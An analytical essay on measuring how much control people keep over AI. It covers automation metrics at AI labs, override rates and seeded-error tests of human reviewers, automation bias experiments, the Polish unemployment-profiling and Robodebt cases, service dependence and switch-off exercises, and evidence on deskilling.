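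They acknowledge that the answers would be subjective and that researchers may want to play down AI's part to protect their reputations. The trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues suggests that even honest researchers may not notice AI's influence, so such a survey would probably give too low a figure. It could still show a trend if people underestimated AI's part by about the same amount each year.

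The second metric is how researchers spend their time. Software on their computers would sort what they do into categories such as designing experiments, instructing AI or reviewing its output. A shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. Review time is harder to interpret because it depends on the volume of work. If a researcher spends ten hours a week reviewing 100 outputs, each gets six minutes. If the agents then produce 1,000 outputs a week, the same ten hours leave 36 seconds for each, but the time records would not change. It therefore makes sense to combine this metric with another of the 14, the proportion of AI-generated outputs that turn out to have defects.

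The third is a list of AI permissions. For each type of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, a company would state what level of human approval an AI system needs, if any. Companies that use agents already have to make these choices, so compiling the list would take fairly little work. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag behind events because they record automation that has already happened. A permission list could be used to spot changes earlier, since a company would normally grant a permission before agents make much use of it. But formal permissions can differ from practice, for example when managers readily grant exceptions or approve requests without much thought.

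The paper appeared in March 2026, and by the autumn two of the largest AI companies were publishing broadly similar figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) classified the output of its researchers' coding agents by research phase. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text the agents generated, and OpenAI stated that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. However, the volume of text is a weak measure of influence, because advice to cancel a project can fit in one line.

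In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave new estimates of how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results:

| Tasks given to agents | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% |
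| Two to four hours of human work, October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models, August to October | 25% |

The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not the share of all such research that OpenAI has automated. If researchers hand over 30% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents complete about 14% of all such tasks on their own. If researchers handed over 60% and the success rate stayed the same, the agents' share would double to 28%, but the published figure would still be 46%.

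The figure can also rise when the agents have not improved, because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. At the success rates in the table, the overall rate would be 52% if delegated tasks were split evenly between the two types of work, and 68% if 80% of them were monitoring. Keeping the mix of tasks fixed, as with the basket of decisions, would separate improvement in the agents from changes in delegation. It would also help to know how many tasks of each type researchers still do themselves.

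Completing a task is also different from deciding what happens to the result. An agent may write a fix on its own but still need an engineer's permission to deploy it. OpenAI's figures are therefore evidence about how much work AI can take over, while the permission list and the survey of high-stakes decisions come closer to measuring control.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research phases, while Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale of automation. If both companies published the grade of automation within each phase, outsiders could compare the companies and see whether AI had moved from building and running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

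Checking the figures would still be difficult. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear that the government would intervene. Outside evaluators can help, but only within limits. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR access to confidential information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide that one company had handed far more decisions to AI than the rest.

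### What an average hides

Several parts of this measurement are hard to collect and awkward to present, so a single index is tempting. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, proposes an Autonomy Index for systems such as power grids and financial markets:

AIx = (D + E + R + M) / 4

Each part runs from 0 to 1. D, decision independence, is the proportion of operational decisions that go ahead without a human override. E, execution autonomy, is how far the system carries out its own decisions. R is how well the system adapts in real time, and M is its capacity to modify itself. Nogay gives scores for four sectors, including 0.65 for smart grids and 0.80 for finance, but describes them as illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

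The problem with the formula is that it averages its four parts. In an office where software produces a verdict on every case and staff enter it by hand without ever overriding one, D is 1. If the software follows fixed instructions, does not adapt and cannot change itself, the other three parts are 0 and the index is 0.25. An office where all four parts are 0.25 gets the same score, although its staff override three out of every four decisions. Both offices look mostly human-run on a scale from 0 to 1, but people in the first no longer affect the outcome.

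Multiplying the parts would be worse, because a zero in any part would make the whole Autonomy Index zero, and the first office would score 0. Nogay multiplies the parts in a companion index of how deeply AI is built into infrastructure. Publishing the four numbers side by side would avoid both problems, and D is the first to look at for questions about human influence.

Even D cannot distinguish an official who studies every case and agrees with the software from one who never opens a file.

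## How often people overrule AI

The override rate is the fraction of AI decisions or recommendations that a human reviewer changes or stops. It seems to measure control directly, because a reviewer who sometimes overrules the software clearly has some power over the outcome. It is easy to collect wherever an office stores both the software's recommendation and the final decision.

Even careful reviewers can have a low rate of overruling AI, because they should rarely overrule software that is rarely wrong. As AI improves, the rate will probably fall even in offices where officials study every file.

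### Three numbers behind the rate

The override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how well reviewers distinguish its errors from its correct outputs:

O = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The override rate is O = ed + (1 − e)f, where e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule. The first term covers justified overrides, and the second covers mistaken ones. Ordinary records contain only O.

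Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year and replaces its software with a better model after the first year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 500 | 100 |
| Cases overruled | 100 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 40 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overruled | 40 | 10 |
| Override rate (O) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 12% | 40% |
| Errors that get through | 440 | 60 |

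In the first year, f is 40 out of 9,500, or about 0.42%, so O = 0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 0.0042 ≈ 1%. In the second year, f is about 0.1%, so O = 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.5%.

Reviewers catch more than three times the share of errors they did in the first year, although the halved override rate looks like a loss of control. Most of the benefit to the public comes from the better software. If reviewers had still caught only 12% of errors in the second year, 88 would have got through instead of 60.

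The override rate can stay steady even when review is useless. If bored reviewers overrule one case in 100 at random, they stop 1% of the AI's wrong decisions and 1% of its correct ones. The override rate is then 1% however often the AI is wrong, so a regulator can't treat that rate as proof of oversight.

The override rate is more useful alongside an independent measurement of the AI's error rate. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of cases they overrule, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If an office overrules the AI in 1% of cases and auditors find that the AI gets 10% wrong, the office's reviewers catch at most a tenth of the errors.

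### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be right, but Anthropic had a reason to favour this reading, because it was announcing a mode with fewer prompts. The approval rate alone can't show how carefully users review the commands. If about 3% of the commands deserved refusal, users could reach a 97% approval rate by judging every command correctly or by refusing 3% of them at random.

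An override is also harder to define for agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier whose output goes to a person. An agent takes many steps, and its user can supervise it by approving each step or by watching and interrupting.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions and compared users with different amounts of experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

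As people gain experience, they exert less control through approvals but more through interruptions. Anthropic attributes both trends to a change of strategy: new users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. If their turns are also longer, they have more opportunities to interrupt each one. The Decoder notes that even these users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

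Counting every interruption as an override would exaggerate how often people reject the agent's work, because many interruptions happen for other reasons. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had received enough help to carry on alone.

Ignoring the agent's questions would understate how much control people have. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. A user who answers such a question may set the direction of the whole project without overruling anything, although the agent chooses when to ask.

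Anthropic's own staff followed the same pattern as the two-year example. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less was probably a reasonable response to a better agent. But these figures don't measure the share of remaining mistakes that staff caught, which could have risen or fallen.

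In products that customers built on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise least closely where a mistake is hardest to spot.

### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures d directly. An auditor takes closed cases with a known right answer, changes the AI's recommendation to a wrong one, and adds the cases, unmarked, to the reviewers' normal queue. The auditor then counts how many of the wrong recommendations the reviewers stop, and withdraws the rest before they affect anyone.

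If reviewers catch 24 of 200 planted errors, the estimate of d is 12%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 7.5% and 16.5%. A test of this size would easily detect the rise from 12% to 40% in the example. It could not reliably detect a rise from 12% to 15%, because the difference between two such tests has a margin of error of nearly seven points. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many planted errors.

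Reviewers who reject everything would catch every planted error, so the auditor must also measure f. Planting correct cases is an inefficient way to do this, because at the first-year value of f, reviewers would overrule fewer than one of 200 correct cases. It is easier to have experts re-examine the cases that reviewers overruled. There are only 100 of these in the first year, and the experts would find 60 overrides justified and 40 mistaken.

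Together, the two checks also let an office estimate how often its AI is wrong without having experts repeat all 10,000 decisions. If 60 justified overrides represent 12% of all errors, the AI made about 500 errors. Allowing for the margin on d alone, the total could be anywhere from about 360 to 800.

This calculation assumes that reviewers find planted errors as easy to catch as real ones, which depends on what the auditor plants. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed how much the type of error matters. They asked 2,784 paid online workers to check greenhouse gas emission figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the mistakes.

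Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of conceptual errors, where spotting the mistake required understanding the rules about which emissions count. An office that tested its reviewers by planting only typing mistakes could report a detection rate of 82%. If nine in ten of its software's real errors were conceptual, its reviewers would be catching about 36% of them all.

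Auditors who plant errors to test reviewers should base them on mistakes the AI has really made and publish the results by type of error. They also need to keep some of the same types in every test so that results can be compared over time. Even then, most planted errors are of kinds the auditors expect, so reviewers could catch them and still miss a new model's unfamiliar mistakes.

### What experiments show about automation bias

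Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Laboratory experiments on it closely resemble seeded-error tests and give some idea of what offices might find if they ran such tests.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

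| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can defer to false advice, but it is a poor guide to how often patients are harmed, because the AI was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong.

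Other medical experiments found effects in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice. The article adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. If this holds outside medicine, detection rates for simple clerical errors will overstate how well officials supervise difficult decisions.

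An AI's explanations do not reliably help people catch its errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate. Auditors should therefore plant errors together with whatever explanation the real system would give.

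Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This small amount of extra work led people to make fewer corrections, both mistaken and justified, so accuracy barely changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those with a favourable view missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures.

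In this experiment, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, cites research in which early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, so the result may not hold in an office whose staff have used reliable software for years. The report also finds that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a detection rate from one office is weak evidence about another.

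Some researchers separate deference from honest agreement by asking people for their own answers before showing them the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, measures automation bias as the rate at which wrong AI output overturns an initially correct human judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, looks for cases where people switch from their first answer to follow incorrect advice. Offices could do the same, even for decisions with no single right answer, by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random sample of cases until the official has recorded a view.

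The method detects when people follow bad advice, but it can miss when they fail to act because the AI gave no warning. For example, fraud software might not flag a suspicious claim, and the official might then pay it without checking. To detect these failures, auditors would need to plant some cases in which the AI doesn't flag a problem that it should.

### How long reviewers take

Review time is a useful addition to the seeded-error test because offices can record it for every case. Very short times are strong evidence that nobody is reviewing. An official who approves a file in six seconds has not read it if reading it takes at least four minutes.

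Outsiders can use staffing figures to make a similar check. At ten minutes per file, reviewing 10,000 files takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. If the office employs one half-time reviewer, that person can't have read much more than half of the files, even if all of them are signed.

Longer times are harder to interpret. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so the time spent did not show whether they had noticed a problem. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy until the researchers accounted for differences between participants. After that adjustment, those who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

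Reviewers also need more time for some decisions than for others. The EDPS observes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A national average of review times would combine these different tasks. Offices could instead have experts time a careful review of each type of case, then publish the share of real reviews that took less than half that time. That share would reveal hurried reviews, but not whether the slower reviewers were paying attention.

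### When reviewers notice and approve anyway

Poland's job centres are an older example of very low override rates. From 2014 to 2019, they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, explains that the algorithm scored 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and time out of work. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The government intended the profile as advice and left the final decision to the counsellor.

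Staff accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. If even 5% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 12% of those. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues add in *Time to Question if We Should* that the system ran almost automatically even when counsellors knew a profile was wrong. Those counsellors did not suffer from automation bias in the usual sense, because they had seen the mistake and let it stand.

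The counsellors' working conditions help to explain why. Delobelle and colleagues report that the system recorded each time a counsellor overruled it. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on Polish counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and criticises earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking.

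The 99.4% may also understate some counsellors' influence. HIIG found that for many, the computer effectively made the decision, but others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A counsellor could have done this by choosing different answers during the interview, so that the algorithm produced the desired profile and the records showed agreement.

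In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

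A seeded-error test might have caught the lack of review, but only if the tester was willing to count the notices as errors. When an agency decides for itself what counts as an error, reviewers can score well by correctly enforcing a bad policy. Independent auditors or courts would need to make that decision instead.

Loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect without any explicit target. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, so training them to recognise bias might change little.

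Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of American caseworkers discussing whether the government should intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they argued that it gave too much weight to historical data and certain risk factors. Agencies should publish override rates separately for low, middle and high scores, because a single rate would average cases where caseworkers considered the score with cases where they disregarded it.

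### Measuring the authority to intervene

Detecting an error is only one part of effective oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on a 2025 seminar where experts from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law identified four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need access to the relevant information (epistemic access), the power to change the outcome (causal power), enough self-control to do the job, and intentions that fit their role.

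Seeded-error tests mostly measure the first condition. An office could test causal power by tracking what happens to seeded errors after reviewers flag them. If reviewers flag 80 of 200 errors but managers reverse half of those interventions, reviewers detect 40% of the errors and the institution corrects only 20%. For real cases, the office could publish the share of overrides that stand and how long each takes to have an effect. An override may do little for the person concerned if it arrives after a benefit has stopped or a loan offer has expired.

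Reviewers should also face no penalty for overruling the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overrides not harm the careers of staff who are measured by throughput, and that training include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Auditors could check whether time spent on an override counts against an official's targets, and whether officials who override more often receive worse appraisals. An anonymous survey could also ask officials whether they had approved a decision they believed was wrong, which in Poland might have revealed more than testing their attention.

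These measures would make vague legal duties more specific. EU guidelines on automated decisions require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes oversight meaningful. The UN Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026, has also said that human oversight is not a measurable requirement. Regulators could make part of it measurable by requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of each serious type of error. Setting that minimum would remain a political choice. Offices would have to repeat the tests regularly, because reviewers who seldom do the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it.

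## How far essential services depend on AI

Another reason people need the skill to do the work themselves is that the AI may stop working. A simple test of dependence is to ask how much of the service would continue if someone switched the AI off, how long it would last, and what skills, staff, time and money people would need to take it over. The last part of the test concerns reversibility, which means whether people could in practice take a function back from AI.

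A service's dependence on AI is different from the share of its decisions that are automated. Officials may decide every benefits claim themselves but rely on software to read and summarise the files, so that work would stop without it. A city may have software renew every parking permit but depend on it little, because it could extend all permits for a month during an outage.

### A hospital without its AI

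Suppose a hospital's imaging department receives 400 scans a day. AI drafts a report on each one, and five radiologists check and sign 80 reports each. Without the drafts, a radiologist can report only 40 scans a day. Two of the five have always worked with AI and can't yet report safely without it.

| Part of dependence | Result in this hospital |
|---|---|
| Share of the service that runs through AI | 100% of scans |
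| Independent suppliers | Two companies, both using the same cloud provider |
| Tested manual fallback | 120 scans a day, or 30% of normal |
| Staff still able to do the work | Three of five |
| Time to restore | One hour if one company fails, unknown if the cloud fails |

If one of the companies fails, the department can switch to the other within an hour. If the cloud provider fails, both products stop and three radiologists have to manage alone. A hospital with one supplier and ten radiologists who can all work unaided would score worse on number of suppliers but could carry on as normal if its AI failed.

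Whether 30% is enough depends on which scans can wait. If 100 a day are urgent, the three radiologists can read them all with little time to spare, but 280 others join a queue each day. After five days the queue is 1,400 scans long. When the AI returns, the department can again read 400 scans a day, which only keeps up with new arrivals. With 10% overtime, clearing the queue takes another 35 days. The time to restore should therefore run until the queue is gone, in this case 40 days after the outage began.

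Taking the work back from AI permanently would require ten radiologists who can work unaided, seven more than the department has. Specialist training in radiology takes five years in the UK, so money alone would not fill the gap quickly. The hospital could hire temporary staff, but only if other hospitals did not need them at the same time. If 50 hospitals all plan to call the same 20 radiologists, the country has no workable fallback, but each hospital's plan may look sound, and an average of the hospitals' own figures would not show the shortage.

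### Switch-off exercises

A written fallback plan is weak evidence that people could take over from the AI. The hospital could test its plan safely by giving radiologists a random sample of scans without the AI's drafts, then comparing their reports with the AI's before anyone treats the patients. This would measure speed and accuracy, but not how the department copes under pressure. Testing that would require the whole department to work a shift without AI, with the system on standby. A one-hour exercise would miss fatigue and growing queues, and if managers announce the exercise in advance, they may bring in extra staff for the day, making the department seem better prepared than it is.

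Financial regulators have begun to recommend something similar. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor cross-border risks, published the consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The report advises firms that use outside AI for important, high-risk work to have an exit strategy, such as switching to another supplier or continuing the service manually. It also suggests that firms and their AI suppliers test scenarios together.

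One of its case studies shows how hard manual operation could become. A large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Staff used to answer in one to three business days, and AI now produces a draft in about 45 seconds for underwriters to review. The old times presumably included waiting, so the amount of work per request can't be worked out from them. If each request took one hour of work, handling them all manually would require about 25 full-time staff. The insurer can return to manual operation only if it still employs enough people who know how to write the assessments and can leave their other work.

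Exercises that mention AI do not necessarily test dependence on it. In 2026, a British industry group added AI to its library of scenarios for financial firms. In one scenario, criminals use AI to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts. That tests whether the firm can withstand an attack that uses AI, not whether it can operate without AI. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has urged firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms or a shared technology at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). That is closer to preparing to operate without AI. The board published the final version of its practices for adopting AI in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the document names workforce deskilling as a risk, but all 12 practices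 are voluntary.

Real outages provide some evidence without any exercise. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to trade, but it does not show that they needed it. They may have put off a trade for an hour without losing much. Outages of several days would be more informative.

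### What financial regulators can see

Finance has the most developed plans for measuring dependence. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none more often. Many asked whether firms bought their AI from outside, but only a few asked how critical that AI was, and there was little sign that any examined in depth how easily firms could replace it.

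The report proposes indicators for these gaps. For criticality, regulators could keep registers of the AI services that firms could not operate without. For concentration, they could count how many critical services rely on one supplier or a closely connected group. For substitutability, they could estimate the cost and time needed to switch. They could also measure the share of the financial sector's assets belonging to firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI. These indicators cover suppliers well, but none of the indicators for outside suppliers measures how much work a firm's own staff could do if no AI were available.

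The best public figures come from the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's surveys of British firms:

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI use cases implemented by third parties | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model providers' share of providers named | 18% | 44% |

Both trends suggest growing dependence on a few suppliers. But the second figure counts how often firms named a provider, and neither it nor the count of use cases measures the volume of work. Firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material, so much of the growth may be in work they could do without for a while.

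Definitions also affect the figures. The Financial Stability Board found that when firms buy a model and modify it, some report it as third-party and others as their own. If a bank started reporting such a model as its own, its reported dependence on third parties would fall even though it still used the same model.

### The EU's register of technology suppliers

The EU has gone further by requiring banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information technology services. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, firms submit this register to national regulators, who pass it to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities.

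For services that support critical or important functions, firms state how easily they could replace the supplier, whether they have an exit plan, how hard it would be to bring the service back in-house and what would happen if the service stopped. They also list important subcontractors, which could reveal the problem in the hospital example, where two suppliers use the same cloud. The supervisory authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers to oversee directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

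It would be difficult to measure dependence on AI with this register. Its standard list of service types has categories for cloud computing, data analysis and software, but none for AI. If a bank's accounting software gains an AI assistant, the software's entry may not change. Because the register covers contracts, it also omits AI that a bank builds itself. It may omit freely downloadable models too, because firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, according to the Financial Stability Board.

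The answers about replacement are the firms' own judgements, and a firm can truthfully report an exit plan that nobody has tried. The EU could fix much of this by adding three fields: whether the service relies on AI, when the firm last ran the function without it, and what share of the normal work the firm completed during that test. The third would be the most informative, and firms that had never run such a test would have to leave it blank.

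### Energy, health and government

Electricity regulators come closest to requiring a test of whether a service can run with its AI switched off. In North America, a mandatory reliability standard requires main grid operators to plan for losing their control centre. They must be able to move to a backup within two hours, and once a year they must test the move and run on the backup for at least two hours. The same format, with a deadline, a minimum duration and a record of the result, would suit an AI switch-off test. Under the current standard, however, an operator could pass with a backup centre that runs the same AI as the main one.

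Data on AI in health care mostly measures adoption. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. This matters for fallback plans because, if that company fails, a hospital may lose both the AI's predictions and the patient histories that doctors need to work without the AI.

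Governments' AI registers can help to identify suppliers. In the US federal inventory, for instance, agencies report whether they developed a system in-house or under contract. But this doesn't show how much an agency depends on the system. A purchased system may be easier to abandon than one the agency built itself, which may have replaced the only people who knew how to do the work.

### Dependence on AI and dependence on foreign suppliers

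Political debate about dependence often concerns foreign suppliers, which is a separate problem. A country's tax office might run a freely downloadable model on its own servers. No foreign company could switch the model off, but if the office had dismissed its assessors, nobody could calculate taxes by hand. Another country's tax office might buy all its AI from a single foreign company but keep enough trained assessors to carry on without it. That office would depend less on AI than the first, despite depending more on a foreign supplier.

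Building a national AI industry would help the second country but not the first. It could even make people in the first country less worried about losing the assessors, because the system would feel like their own. Indicators should therefore record human capacity and foreign supply separately. A combined index could improve as a country replaced foreign AI with domestic AI, even if its ability to work without AI declined.

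Reliance on foreign suppliers still affects who has influence. A supplier can raise its prices or withdraw the product, and the Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may change the model behind a service without adequate notice. After such a change, an office could decide cases differently even though nobody there had chosen a new policy.

An accurate count of suppliers covers each layer of the supply chain. The Financial Stability Board lists five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. It considers specialised chips the most concentrated. If an office can choose among six applications that use three models on one cloud, it has six suppliers at the application layer, but the relevant number is one for a cloud outage and three for a model error. Freely downloadable models reduce dependence on model suppliers, and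 running them on local servers also removes the need for an outside cloud, but the office still has to buy the servers' chips.

### Evidence on lost skills

Human capacity could also fall while staff numbers stay the same, if people lose the skill to do the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that people stay competent through practice and that AI is taking that practice away. It says that in many cases the person overseeing an AI could no longer do the job without it, but offers no new data on skill loss to support this.

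The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors still did some examinations without the AI, and the study compared unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

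Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the fall.

The study's weakness is that it compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths even if they had lost no skill. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Three months is a short time for experts to forget how to recognise something, so the doctors may merely have become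 less attentive when the AI was off. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose growth goes unnoticed, but it matters for the remedy, since attention may recover faster than skill.

Randomised trials avoid comparing different periods, but the clearest ones concern learners. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice, but 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without it. A version designed to give hints largely removed the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

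These trials show that people may fail to acquire a skill when AI does the work, which is different from experts losing a skill they already have. For a service that must last for decades, failure to acquire skills may be the larger problem. Experienced radiologists could keep their abilities until they retire, leaving the hospital with nobody who has learned to replace them. The trials also suggest that, if the AI is designed well, people can use it heavily and still become skilled.

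A better study of experts would randomly assign some of them to work with AI for a year and regularly test everyone without it. To have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, the study would need roughly 800 unaided examinations per group, and more if doctors differ greatly from one another. A single hospital may struggle to reach that number, which is a good reason for several countries to pool results from the same test.

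### Scores for reversibility and reliance

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a scoring system for deciding which jobs to automate. They work at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, though their system is not the bank's official policy. One of its scores, resilience reduction, runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more risk:

RR = 0.35 × RC + 0.35 × AD + 0.30 × CR

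RC covers recovery, including whether a manual fallback exists and how much downtime the bank can tolerate. AD covers how well the role deals with new threats and how often cases go to a person. CR counts the other automated systems that depend on the role. If the score is 0.70 or more, the role stays with people.

The inputs are sensible, but the weights come from consensus among the lab's own experts. A role with the worst possible recovery score (1), 0.5 for AD and 0.4 for CR has a resilience score of 0.645 and passes. If recovery had a weight of 0.5 and the other parts 0.25 each, the same role would score 0.725 and fail. The evidence doesn't favour either set of weights. In one of the lab's examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores about 0.61 and passes this check.

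Two other choices matter as much. The system includes the cost of bringing back human oversight but caps it at €500,000, even if the actual cost is €50 million. It also assumes that resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable, so a role that scores 0.71 today would pass next year even if nobody created a fallback. More reliable AI fails less often, but it also gives people less practice at taking over.

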